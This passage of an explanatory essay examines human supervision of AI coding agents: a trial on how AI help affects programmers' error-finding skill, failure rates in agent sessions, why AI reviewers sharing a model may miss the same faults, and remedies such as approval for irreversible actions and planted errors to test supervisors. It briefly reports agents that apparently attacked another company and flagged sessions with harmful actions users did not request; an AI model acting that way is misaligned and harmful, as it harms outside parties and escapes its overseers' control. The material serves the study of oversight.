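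Adding AI reviewers may not relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of coping with a large volume of code changes. The interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review when they already have too much to review, so this finding doesn't show that it fails to help.

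### Learning to find errors

A reviewer who has enough time still needs the skill to recognise faulty work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn that skill when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research during a fellowship there.

The researchers randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. One group could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, what pieces of code did and finding errors.

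The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

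The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them to find errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, people who work with AI help miss the experience they would later need to diagnose failures as supervisors. In the verification-capacity model, such a supervisor would start with little expertise.

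Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how participants used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
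| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but participants chose their own approach, so the result could instead reflect stronger programmers asking better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it, but they too had chosen whether to ask.

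The programming trial measured learning within about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work. It also used a chat assistant rather than agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people don't have to think about what to ask. The trial didn't test this, but it is plausible because the participants who handed over all the coding scored well below average.

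### How agents differ from plants and vehicles

Supervisors of AI agents get far more practice with failure than pipeline or reactor operators. In Anthropic's session data, 8 or 9 per cent of sessions failed to reach even partial success when the user had at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Someone who ran ten such sessions a day, 225 days a year, would see about 190 failures a year, while the operator of one highly reliable process may go more than a decade before seeing one.

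Knowledge of the task seems to help people recover. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Some of this difference may be circular, because an AI model judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and a person whose session is going well may look more expert.

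This practice mostly involves visible failures, such as error messages and failed tests. An agent can also produce faults that are harder to see, such as code that runs and passes its tests but does the wrong thing in a case nobody tested. Experienced developers often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they took the valve light to mean that the valve was closed.

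Even a company that builds agents can be slow to recognise what they have done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked another company between 11 and 13 July. This was about nine days after the attack began.

Copies of one model can also share a flaw, which weakens automated review. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of the faults in code from an unrelated model. If the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code are copies of the same model, the flaw that caused half of the faults may also make the reviewer miss all of that half. It would then miss 50 per cent plus a tenth of the rest, or 55 per cent. Adding a second reviewer built on that model would not help with the shared half. A human reviewer might, but people now look at a smaller share of the work. Once someone diagnoses a shared flaw,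 however, one correction may fix every copy.

Tasks also vary much more than in a control room. A pipeline operator watches the same lines every day and can learn how they normally behave. Someone with five agents may be supervising a database repair, a new web page and three kinds of data analysis. Anthropic gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner in the programming language Rust and is asking a first question about it. The same supervisor can be an expert on one agent's work and a novice on the next, so years of experience are a weak guide to whether that person can catch a particular mistake. Switching between agents also takes time, as switching between drones did for their supervisors.

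### Which industrial remedies carry over

Stopping safely is easier for most software agents than for an aircraft or a ferry. A paused agent usually does no harm, and developers can undo many of its changes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, so a company could require approval for those and let the rest proceed. The estimate relies on an AI model that judged each action without a full view of the customer's systems.

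Agents can also stop to ask for clarification, so the supervisor doesn't have to notice every problem. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. But a person supervising many agents on hard tasks may face a queue of questions, as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco blackout, and may answer them too quickly.

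Anthropic has some evidence that automatic blocking works in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

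Alerts on patterns across agents, like the one Waymo added for cars at dark traffic signals, would help companies notice faults that several agents share. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes monitoring the supervisors, such as by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. The paper reports no trial of this, and it warns that employers could misuse the data to judge staff performance.

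The same paper recommends planting known errors in agents' work and giving a break, a different task or more training to supervisors who miss them. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention across a large group, but measuring one person's attention takes more planted errors per person. With ten, a supervisor who catches 14 per cent would usually find one or two, and one who catches half would usually find four to six. If one request in 100 contained a planted error and the supervisor handled 100 requests a day, the test would take about two weeks of work.

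Anthropic's experiment could not show whether planted errors also make supervisors more careful, because each tester saw only one. Practice with frequent targets helped searchers in the luggage experiments, but they were looking for familiar objects. A supervisor who gets better at spotting planted commands may still miss a fault in the logic of a long program, so some of the planted errors would have to look like finished work.

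Regular work without AI could preserve the knowledge needed to find such faults. The paper recommends it for experienced staff, and the programming trial gives a reason to include beginners, who may need to make and fix their own errors before they supervise an agent. But the trial didn't measure how participants later supervised agents, so it doesn't show how much unaided work is enough.
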